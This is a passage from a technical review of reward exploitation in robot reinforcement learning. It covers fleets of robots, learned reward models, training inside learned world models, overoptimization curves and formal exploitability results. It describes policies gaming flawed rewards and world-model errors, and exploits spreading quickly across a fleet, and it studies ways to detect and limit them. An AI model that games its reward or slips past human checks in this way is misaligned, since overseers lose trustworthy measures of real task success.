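| QT-Opt, seven arms, 2018 | 580,000 | 1 in 190,000 | 58 |

Large fleets mainly reduce the time needed to collect episodes. At one minute per episode, 96 robots would match QT-Opt's 580,000 attempts in a little over four days.

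### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single VLA on eight tasks using 16 two-armed robots. Four robots did the four grocery-restocking tasks. The other 12 brewed tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails or packed shoes, with three robots on each task. These longer tasks usually took three to five minutes.

The policy first learned from 652.5 hours of stored data. The fleet then practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours in total, while a central computer trained the policy on a roughly even mix of stored and new data. Each episode received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues don't state who or what judged success during training.

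For the final evaluation, trained people scored each step of the longer tasks, giving half marks for a small imperfection or a single retry. The average score across all eight tasks was 0.76 after imitation of demonstrations, 0.88 after reinforcement learning on the stored data and 0.95 after the fleet had practised. Fleet practice accounted for a little over a third of the total gain. In the grocery tasks, the robot had to find the item named in the instruction among other items. Final success rates were between 97% and 100%, so the robot can't often have picked the wrong one in those trials.

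Operators took control when an attempt needed correction, and the system stored their actions alongside the robot's own. One success label covered the whole episode. If an operator rescued a failing attempt, the label would be correct, but the resulting reward could wrongly credit the robot's earlier mistake.

The policy could also exploit errors in the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Wang and colleagues limit this by basing the critic's training targets on the range of values it gives to actions in the data. They choose a lower point in that range when the estimates are less certain.

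Each task received less practice than the number of robots suggests. In a separate eight-hour test of the data system, 16 robots produced 1,604 episodes. At the same pace, four hours would produce about 800 episodes, or an average of 100 per task. A fleet that trains one policy on many tasks may give each task no more episodes than a single-robot run does. The tasks share a network, though, so a mistake learned on one could affect another.

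### From four robots to 96

Yu and colleagues varied the number of robots but kept the collection time per robot fixed, so larger fleets collected more episodes. The policies had already learned from demonstrations and human corrections, and people gave no more corrections during this stage. Operators reset the scene and labelled each episode as a success or failure.

The training method imitates successful episodes and uses failures to determine which parts of them to train on most. After a failure, it takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the episode. It then searches the stored successes for the ten most similar segments and samples their actions more often in training.

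The table shows success rates in percent. Each comes from 120 trials on two robots that had not collected training data.

| Task | Before | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| Folding clothes | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Charging a phone | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
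| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

Larger fleets generally did better, although the increase in phone packaging successes from 114 to 118 at the last step up in fleet size could easily be chance. More robots also meant more variety in cameras, joints and workspaces, so the gains may not come from the number of episodes alone.

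In every task, the policy got worse after training on data from the smallest fleet. On phone packaging, four robots working at the pace of those in the 96-robot run would have collected about 410 episodes, similar to many single-robot budgets. Success fell by 28 percentage points even though people had judged every episode. Yu and colleagues suggest that the small fleets had too few successes to cover the situations where the policy failed. Someone who saw the same drop with a learned reward model might well blame reward exploitation, so experiments on small samples need a comparison with human labels.

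This study by Yu and colleagues didn't use a learned reward, so it can't show whether larger fleets exploit learned rewards more. It also doesn't measure errors in the operators' labels. Across the fleet, a new episode needed a label every 2.5 seconds on average, so a few mistakes seem likely.

The method might be unusually sensitive to false positives if a reward model replaced the operators. A failed episode labeled a success would join the examples to imitate. Later failures of the same kind would closely resemble it, so the search would tend to select it and increase its influence.

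A small change to the experiment would test premise 5 directly. A frozen reward model could supply the training labels while operators record separate labels that the algorithm doesn't use. If premise 5 is right, the share of episodes that the reward model wrongly marks as successes should rise as the fleet grows. Control runs with human labels would show how much of any fall in success comes from having too little data.

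### Learned rewards in autonomous practice

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) come closer to the situation in premise 5. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on demonstrations to predict how many steps remained until a goal. A frozen copy of that model then supplied both the reward and the success signal while robots practised pushing blocks around a table.

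Write d(o, g) for the predicted number of steps from camera image o to goal g. The reward for moving from one image to the next is

rₜ = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

A robot earns 5 if the estimate falls from 40 steps to 35, and loses 5 if it rises back to 40. The robot therefore can't keep gaining reward by moving in and out of a misleading position. It also earns nothing more by staying there, unlike in *SOLE-R1*.

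A single false gain can still be worth more than real progress. Ghasemipour and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9. If real progress reduces the estimated number of steps remaining by one at each step, its total discounted value is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A movement that wrongly cuts the estimate from 40 to 10 immediately gives a reward of 30. The episode also ends as a success if the estimate falls below a small threshold.

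Success on the real robots still rose, from about 62–63% to 87–88%. One person watched three or four stations for about 20 hours per experiment, mainly to reset them when a block fell off or the blocks needed shuffling. In another experiment, robots at two stations practised pushing a plastic banana for about eight hours, and success rose from about 63% to 85%, although neither the policy nor the reward model had seen that task before.

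These runs are evidence against the idea that a frozen reward will quickly ruin autonomous practice, but they involved at most four robots. Pushing objects around a table may also offer fewer ways to mislead a camera than grasping does. In a simulated insertion task, the camera images didn't show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a small reward when the simulator detected that it had.

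The quality of the reward model mattered too. In simulated block pushing, Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the starting policies the same but used a reward model with the same architecture and no pretraining. When only 10% or 20% of the demonstrations were available, the policies barely improved and results varied widely between runs.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to the learned judge. It describes Recap, a method from Physical Intelligence for training robots on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. Each episode is labeled as a success or failure. Every step before the end subtracts one point, and a failed episode also receives a large final penalty. A value network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success.

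Recap uses the network to estimate whether each action improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold. The policy trains on all the data, with each action labeled positive or negative, and learns to produce positive actions when prompted for them. Human corrections are always labeled positive. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

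The value network can misread an image and mark a bad action as positive. But after each round of collection, Amin and colleagues retrain it on all the data gathered so far for the task. If the bad action led to failures, the failure labels should lower the action's estimated value, a correction that a frozen reward model doesn't get.

### Finding more exploits and copying them

A larger fleet makes a rare exploit more likely to appear at least once, and it gives the algorithm many more opportunities to reinforce the exploit if the reward favours it. Repeated appearances matter when an algorithm discards its data after every round, because it can easily lose a rare exploit between rounds. An exploit with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 episodes would be absent from 98.7% of batches of 126 episodes, the size used in *CriticHack*, but would appear at least once in about 63% of batches of 10,000.

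However, the exploit's share of the data stays at 1 in 10,000 until training changes the policy. If the policy imitates every episode that passes, and the exploit passes as often as a real success, training makes both more common in the same proportion. A policy with 79.2% success and 0.01% exploits would still have less than 0.02% exploits after training eliminated all other failures. The exploit would need some advantage over real success to replace it as the most common outcome.

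An exploit can spread through a fleet quickly once a policy has learned it. In Wang and colleagues' eight-hour test, finished episodes took a median of 41 seconds to reach the training computer, and a new policy typically took another 38 seconds to reach a robot. Fewer people may be watching each robot in a fleet, so an operator could miss behaviour that would be obvious at a single workstation.

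The same network can also distribute corrections. Robots in different places encounter different lighting, camera angles and objects, so a fleet can expose errors that a single laboratory would miss. In the run with 96 robots, some succeeded in most of their episodes while others mostly failed. If a reward model scored every robot highly, people could easily find the mismatch with a modest number of checks.

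### Whether labels can keep up

Fleets can supply the failures that reward models need to learn from. About 35% of Wang and colleagues' stored data, or 227 hours, was failed attempts and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), robot maker AGIBOT's own account of the project, describes a future in which robots in homes, stores and factories continually provide training data. If people label enough of that data, the reward model can improve along with the policy.

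The simplified laws from language models roughly indicate how many labels this would take. In best-of-n selection, multiplying the attempts by 100 adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of optimization. Multiplying the labelled comparisons by 100 lets them support about that much more optimization, if they already include many relevant responses.

By Aouad and colleagues' formula, 300,000 comparisons that include about 600 relevant responses support 6.4 nats of optimization pressure. That is enough for choosing the best of 500 attempts, but choosing the best of 50,000 requires 9.8 nats. If the reward model stays frozen, the pressure exceeds the limit at about 1,600 attempts.

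Restoring the balance would take 30 million comparisons, which nobody is likely to collect. But a fleet's own episodes are all relevant to its task, so each label is much more useful. Labelling all 50,000 attempts would raise the limit to 10.8 nats. In this calculation, about 17,800 labels, or 36% of the attempts, would be enough to match the pressure, so the danger comes from adding episodes without adding labels.

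That percentage relies on the formula's assumption that true rewards are independent and normally distributed. It also assumes that people label correctly and that the reward model learns everything their labels contain. Real networks may need fewer labels because they generalize to similar episodes, although reinforcement learning may raise the number needed because it can apply more optimization pressure than best-of-n selection. If a reward model already accepts a common failure, increasing episodes and labels at the same rate won't correct the error unless the new labels include that failure.

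Labelling every episode would also be expensive. At five seconds per episode, labelling a day's 138,240 episodes would take 192 hours of work, or 24 people working eight-hour shifts. Most of the labels would become less informative as the policy improved, since at a success rate of 98.3% only about 2,300 of the day's episodes would be failures.

Random checks would take less work but would usually miss rare exploits. If people checked 1,000 episodes a day, they would have about a 10% chance a day of seeing an exploit that occurred once in 10,000 episodes. Once it had spread to 1% of episodes, they would see it about ten times a day. Random checks could work if the fleet kept each policy long enough for people to check it, but a system that updates its robots every few minutes would need to pause or roll back the policy.

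*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, concludes that this kind of training depends on a reliable way to check for success. Simulation can provide one without a person labelling each episode. The survey describes PEAR, a system that trained a 27-billion-parameter model entirely in simulation, using only rewards for task success. The model succeeded in 60% of real trials on a two-armed robot it had never trained on, while the original model succeeded in none.

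## What changes when policies train inside a learned world model

A physics simulator can supply almost unlimited practice, but someone has to build each scene and match it to the real one. A world model avoids much of that work by learning from recordings of the robot. Under premise 5, training a policy in a world model should weaken the protection that a small number of real episodes gives against reward exploitation, just as extra episodes from a fleet of robots would.

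Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, describe a typical training loop:

1. The robot runs a policy that has already learned from demonstrations, and the cameras record.
2. A video model trains on the recordings until it can predict the next frames from recent frames and the robot's actions.
3. Starting from a recorded image, the policy chooses a few actions, the world model generates the frames that follow, and the policy chooses its next actions from those frames.
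4. A reward model scores the generated video.
5. The training algorithm updates the policy while the world model stays frozen, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
6. The robot runs the improved policy, and the new recordings refine the world model.

Some world models predict a compressed numerical summary of the scene (a "latent" state) instead of video, but the loop is the same.

### Real episodes no longer measure practice

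*ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mixes episodes imagined by a world model with episodes from the target environment. In the main experiments, that environment is the simulated LIBERO benchmark, which stands in for the real world. A run had 300 training steps of 256 episodes, or 76,800 episodes in total. On average, about 55,000 came from the world model and about 21,800 from the simulator, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. The ratio was similar when a physical robot learned to fold a T-shirt, with 116 imagined episodes and 44 real ones. These counts exclude the recordings used to train the world models beforehand.

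Reporting only the 44 robot episodes would greatly understate how much the policy had practised. By the discovery formula, 44 episodes will probably reveal an exploit only if it occurs at least once in 15 episodes. With 160 episodes, that threshold falls to about once in 54. Chang and colleagues also trained policies entirely on imagined episodes, which required no new real episodes, so the ratio had no upper limit.

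A learned world model can generate episodes faster than a physical robot can run them. The world model in *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates 23 frames a second, so a 160-frame episode takes about 7 seconds. One copy could produce about 500 episodes an hour, not counting the time needed to run and update the policy. Schroeder and colleagues' physical robot ran about 75 an hour.

When a policy trains inside a learned world model, the number of real episodes limits how accurate the model can be, so a small number may make reward exploitation easier. A robot that trains directly on hardware can't exploit a rare state it never reaches. But in a world model trained on few recordings, the policy can easily reach situations that the recordings don't cover, where the predictions may be badly wrong.

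### Where false rewards come from

An imagined episode can earn a false reward in three ways. One is that the reward model may misread accurate images. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Gemini gave full marks to a robot that was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. It would make the same mistake even if a world model predicted that scene perfectly.

The reward model may also score generated images wrongly because they differ from the real images it was trained on. Li, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026), using generated robot videos that included 60 clips that either showed a failure or were impossible to judge. Two standard reward models for generated video gave all 60 a positive score. High-scoring failures included videos where blur or an obstruction hid the defect and videos where almost nothing moved.

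Li and colleagues' own system checks the video for evidence of each requirement and gives no reward if it finds that the task failed. With one underlying model it gave no false positives on the 60 clips, and with another it gave three. But they developed the system using the same videos, and the reference labels were generated automatically. In their training experiments, reinforcement learning also changed the video generator, which can alter any pixel, whereas a robot policy can affect the generated video only through its actions.

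Third, the world model may predict an event that would not happen. Jiang and colleagues show a generated video of a successful grasp alongside the same attempt on the robot, which failed. Even a perfect reward model would score the generated video as a success. *VLAW* attributes such over-optimistic predictions to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Outside robotics, *Wan-R1* (2026) describes training a video generator to solve mazes. The generator could score well by removing walls in later frames, so the reward includes a term that checks whether the maze has stayed the same.

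World models also weaken the argument for premise 2 that a robot has to physically arrange a misleading scene. Inside a world model, a policy only has to find actions whose consequences the model predicts wrongly. Those actions may be as ordinary as closing the gripper slightly too early.

Researchers could separate the three errors by replaying a failed episode's recorded actions through the world model, then scoring both the real and generated videos with the reward model. If the reward model scores the real video as a success, it has misclassified accurate images. If it scores only the generated video as a success, a person can check what that video shows. If it shows the task succeeding, the world model predicted the outcome incorrectly. If it shows the task failing, the reward model misclassified the generated images.

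Some evidence suggests that errors in the world model itself reduce success on real robots. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained a world model on 80 recorded episodes from a two-armed robot, using a method meant to make its predictions follow physical dynamics more closely. Across four tasks, policies trained in this model succeeded on the robot 12 percentage points more often than policies trained in a version built without that method. The initial policy and reward model were the same in both cases.

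### What the theory guarantees

Model exploitation was a known problem well before anyone trained VLAs this way. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, but it didn't work in the actual game. Making the learned game more random made it harder to exploit. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues proposed short imagined rollouts that branch off from recorded states, which gives prediction errors less time to build up.

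*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. Let T be the true transition model and T′ the learned one, and let J be a policy's expected return under either. The two are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

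This is Skalse and colleagues' ordering definition of reward hacking, but it compares two transition models instead of two rewards. The reward is the same under both models, so the definition covers only errors in predicting transitions.

The main theorem concerns policy sets that include every small variation of some policy. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. In the proof, if some small change to a policy raises the predicted return but lowers the true one, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the two models must rank every policy the same way.

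The theorem also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies, so considering only good policies doesn't rule out an inversion, though the inversion it guarantees may be tiny. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a robot with cameras, because it assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and because a policy network can represent only a small part of all possible policies.

When the set of policies is finite, Skalse and colleagues' result (with a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds) guarantees that there is a substitute reward that ranks the policies somewhat differently from the true reward but never reverses the order of any two. No matching guarantee exists for transition models.

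The paper proves this with a counterexample that has two states, two actions and three policies. Each state has one rewarded action. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and the third takes it in only one of the states. The transition model affects how often the third policy is in the state where it earns a reward, but that policy's return always falls between the returns of the other two. Every transition model therefore gives the same ranking, so no model can give a different ranking from the true one and still be safe.

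This counterexample is reassuring if the learner can choose only among those three policies, because even a very inaccurate world model would rank them correctly. It shows only that the guarantee for rewards doesn't extend to world models. Other small sets of policies may contain a pair that the world model ranks in the wrong order.

Trying only a few policies therefore doesn't in general protect a robot from exploiting its world model, but the theorem doesn't show that it will exploit the model either. The theorem for large sets guarantees that a misranked pair exists, but not that it is among the policies a particular run produces. Those policies aren't a random selection, however, because each update moves towards a higher predicted return, so training favours changes that the world model overrates. The number of real episodes doesn't appear in the theorem, although it can affect how accurate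 T′ is.

The paper's positive result allows small reversals. Call two transition models ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies and each prefers its own choice by more than ε. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and learned predictions, over all states and actions. If δ is 0.01, the two never differ by more than one percentage point on the probability of any next-step event. No pair of policies is ε-exploitable if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

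H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and H is 11. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10, which is within the limit. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100, and δ would have to be about 0.0001 for the same guarantee.

This supports using short imagined rollouts, but today's video models are unlikely to meet its conditions. δ is the model's largest error in any situation, so it reaches 1 if the model confidently predicts success for even one grasp that always fails. If ε is also 1, the safe horizon is only 2 steps.

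### Limiting invented success

WoVR limits false successes in the world model's predictions in three ways. The world model always receives the first frame of the episode and the four most recent ones, which helps keep the scene from drifting. Some imagined episodes start from images recorded shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model has fewer frames to predict before reaching it. After a first stage of training, the improved policy runs in the target environment, and the new recordings are used to refine the world model.

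Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO with a VLA trained on one demonstration per task. Each method had a budget of 2,500 simulator episodes for each set of ten tasks. Training directly on those episodes raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that uses a world model without these safeguards, reached 50.9%, and WoVR reached 69.5%.

On two of the four task sets, the safeguards were also removed one at a time. The full method averaged 82.5% success. This fell to 79.7% when every imagined episode started from the beginning, and to 77.5% when all 2,500 recordings came from the initial policy and none from the improved one.

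Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model frozen and train a detector to score each group of eight generated frames for unreliability. They call the unreliable predictions hallucinations. To create training data, they replayed recorded actions through the world model and compared the generated video with the real one, using measures such as depth and movement. The reward becomes

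R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where R is the original reward, H is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the discount.

In a test on 50 generated clips, the detector scored a hallucinated clip higher than a reliable one about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality ranked the clips correctly only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture did not indicate an accurate prediction.

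The discount is fairly weak. With α = 0.3, the setting in most of the experiments, an invented success keeps at least 70% of its reward, while an accurately predicted failure earns nothing. GRPO, the training algorithm, also divides by the spread of rewards within each group of attempts. If an invented success is the only success in its group, this division cancels the discount. The detector can therefore help only when the group contains other successes that it scores as more reliable.

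This may partly explain the mixed results. After 200 training steps, the detector had raised success by 8.0 points on one LIBERO task set and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on a third. With α = 1, success on the third set was 2.2 points higher than without the detector.

ReCal-VLA applies its discount after the division, so it can't cancel in this way. Chang and colleagues measure how far to trust the world model by replaying recorded actions from the target environment. For each attempt they calculate the advantage, which is how much better it did than the rest of its group, once from the true outcomes (b) and once from the imagined ones (a). From these they compute

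λ = Σab / Σa² and κ = Σab / Σb².

The number λ sets the weight of imagined episodes in the policy update. Another number, κ, measures how much of the true signal the world model reproduces. When κ is low, the method collects more episodes from the target environment.

In an example with two groups of four attempts, two attempts in the first group succeed and the world model predicts all four outcomes correctly. In the second group, all four fail but the world model predicts two successes. The imagined advantages are 1 or −1 in both groups, while the true advantages are 1 or −1 in the first group and zero in the second. This gives Σab = 4, Σa² = 8 and Σb² = 4, so λ is 0.5 and κ is 1. The method would halve the weight of imagined episodes. It would not collect extra episodes, because the world model's predictions capture all the true differences between attempts.

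False successes mislead training when a world model assigns them to only some attempts in a group. If it wrongly marks every attempt as successful, it does no direct harm, because no attempt scores above the group's average.

On one LIBERO task set, training only in the world model gave a 75.2% success rate. Adding simulator episodes raised this to 80.6%, and weighting the imagined episodes by a factor λ raised it to 81.4%. Directing simulator episodes towards tasks with mixed outcomes raised it to 85.0%. The weighting added only 0.8 percentage points even though λ stayed below 0.5 throughout, so most of the improvement came from running episodes in the target environment, here the simulator.

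The table gives average success rates in percent. The "simpler method" column shows WMPO for WoVR, WoVR without refinement for HaWMPO on LIBERO, WoVR for HaWMPO on the robot, and training only in the world model for ReCal-VLA.

| Method and setting | Before | Simpler method | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, LIBERO, four task sets | 40.5 | 50.9 | 69.5 |
| WoVR, Franka arm, three tasks | 51.1 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
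| WoVR, AgileX Piper arm, three tasks | 15.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |
| HaWMPO, LIBERO, three task sets | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| HaWMPO, G1 robot, two tasks | 67.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| ReCal-VLA, LIBERO, four task sets | 40.5 | 61.2 | 68.8 |
| ReCal-VLA, T-shirt folding | 58 | 68 | 84 |

Even the simpler methods improved on the initial policy in every row, so imperfect world models did not generally ruin training runs of these lengths. On hardware, WoVR's Franka result comes from 90 trials per policy, but HaWMPO's advantage over WoVR on the G1 is three extra successes in 40 trials, which could easily be chance.

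ReCal-VLA's experiments also allow a comparison at equal episode counts. On LIBERO, 76,800 simulator episodes with true rewards produced 77.2% success, while the same number of imagined episodes produced 61.2%. In T-shirt folding, 160 robot episodes produced 86% success and 160 imagined episodes produced 68%, though each figure comes from a single training run and 50 trials. Errors in the world model and its reward model probably caused both gaps, but they could have done so by making the reward noisier, without the policy learning to exploit them.

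### Imagined and true success as training lengthens

The closest robot equivalent of a language-model overoptimization curve would plot imagined reward and true success over a long training run. Jiang and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both plot something like this, but only in simulation, on LIBERO. The curve that Jiang and colleagues label as success in the "real environment" also comes from the simulator.

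In WoVR's plots, success inside the world model can keep rising while true success lags behind. The gap narrows after new recordings refine the world model. Model exploitation would produce such a gap, but true success doesn't collapse.

Chang and colleagues plot a run that trained only in the world model on one LIBERO task set. Imagined success reached about 85%, while true success stalled at 68.8%. The stall may have been temporary, because in their main results they report 77.6% true success for the same method and task set after 300 steps. If both figures describe the same run, true success was still rising late in training and had not reached the stage of overoptimization where it falls.

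HaWMPO comes closest to showing a fall in true success, although Chen and colleagues do not plot imagined reward. Without the detector, true success on one task set was 50.4% after 80 training steps, 54.2% after 120 and 49.6% after 200. With the detector, it stayed between 52.2% and 52.8%. If each figure comes from LIBERO's usual 500 trials, a drop of 4.6 points would occur by chance about one time in seven. Because such a drop appeared in only one of three task sets, it is weak evidence of overoptimization.

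Measuring the full curve on a physical robot would take fairly little robot time, because only the testing needs the robot. Researchers could freeze the world model and reward model, train for several times the usual length, and save the policy at ten points. Testing each saved policy 50 times would take 500 robot episodes, or about seven hours at 75 an hour. Someone would also have to judge a sample of the generated videos to tell whether a growing gap came from events the world model invented or from the reward model.

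### Whether fresh real episodes correct the model

One reply to premise 5 is that world-model training doesn't have to rely on old recordings. If a policy learns a trick that works only in the world model, the robot will try it, fail and record the failure. The world model can then learn from it.

This correction works best on errors that training has made more frequent. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 episodes will probably not appear in 50 new recordings. But if training has raised its frequency to one in five, those recordings will contain about ten examples. A few real episodes can therefore be very useful if the latest policy produces them.

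WoVR's experiments support this. Adding 1,000 recordings from the initial policy to the first 1,500 raised average success from 75.8% to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. This suggests that which policy made the recordings mattered more than how many were added.

Results on real robots are also encouraging, but less controlled. *VLAW* alternates between collecting robot episodes, updating the world model and training the policy. The success rate rose 39.2 percentage points above the initial policy's, and 11.6 of those points came from adding imagined episodes. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports gains of 36.7 and 26.6 points on two real-robot tasks after two rounds of a similar process. Neither result shows what would have happened with a frozen world model and everything else the same.

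Some hardware runs did well without any correction to the world model. Jiang and colleagues did not refine theirs during their robot experiments. They trained it on 120 to 210 episodes per task, recorded from several versions of the initial policy to cover a wider range of behaviour. Chang and colleagues also left theirs unchanged for T-shirt folding, because replays continued to agree with the robot's results.

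A policy can still go far wrong between updates to the world model. On LIBERO, Chang and colleagues update the model every 20 training steps, and the policy trains on 5,120 episodes in that time. That is slightly more than in an entire *CriticHack* run, although some of the 5,120 come from the simulator and have true rewards.

Fresh recordings also don't correct every source of false reward. Suppose the policy has learned to open the wrong drawer and the reward model marks this as a success. If the world model already predicts the robot's behavior correctly, retraining it on the new recording won't fix the false reward. Only new failure labels for the reward model would help. *VLAW* trained its reward model on such labels only in the first round, and ReCal-VLA kept its reward model frozen throughout.
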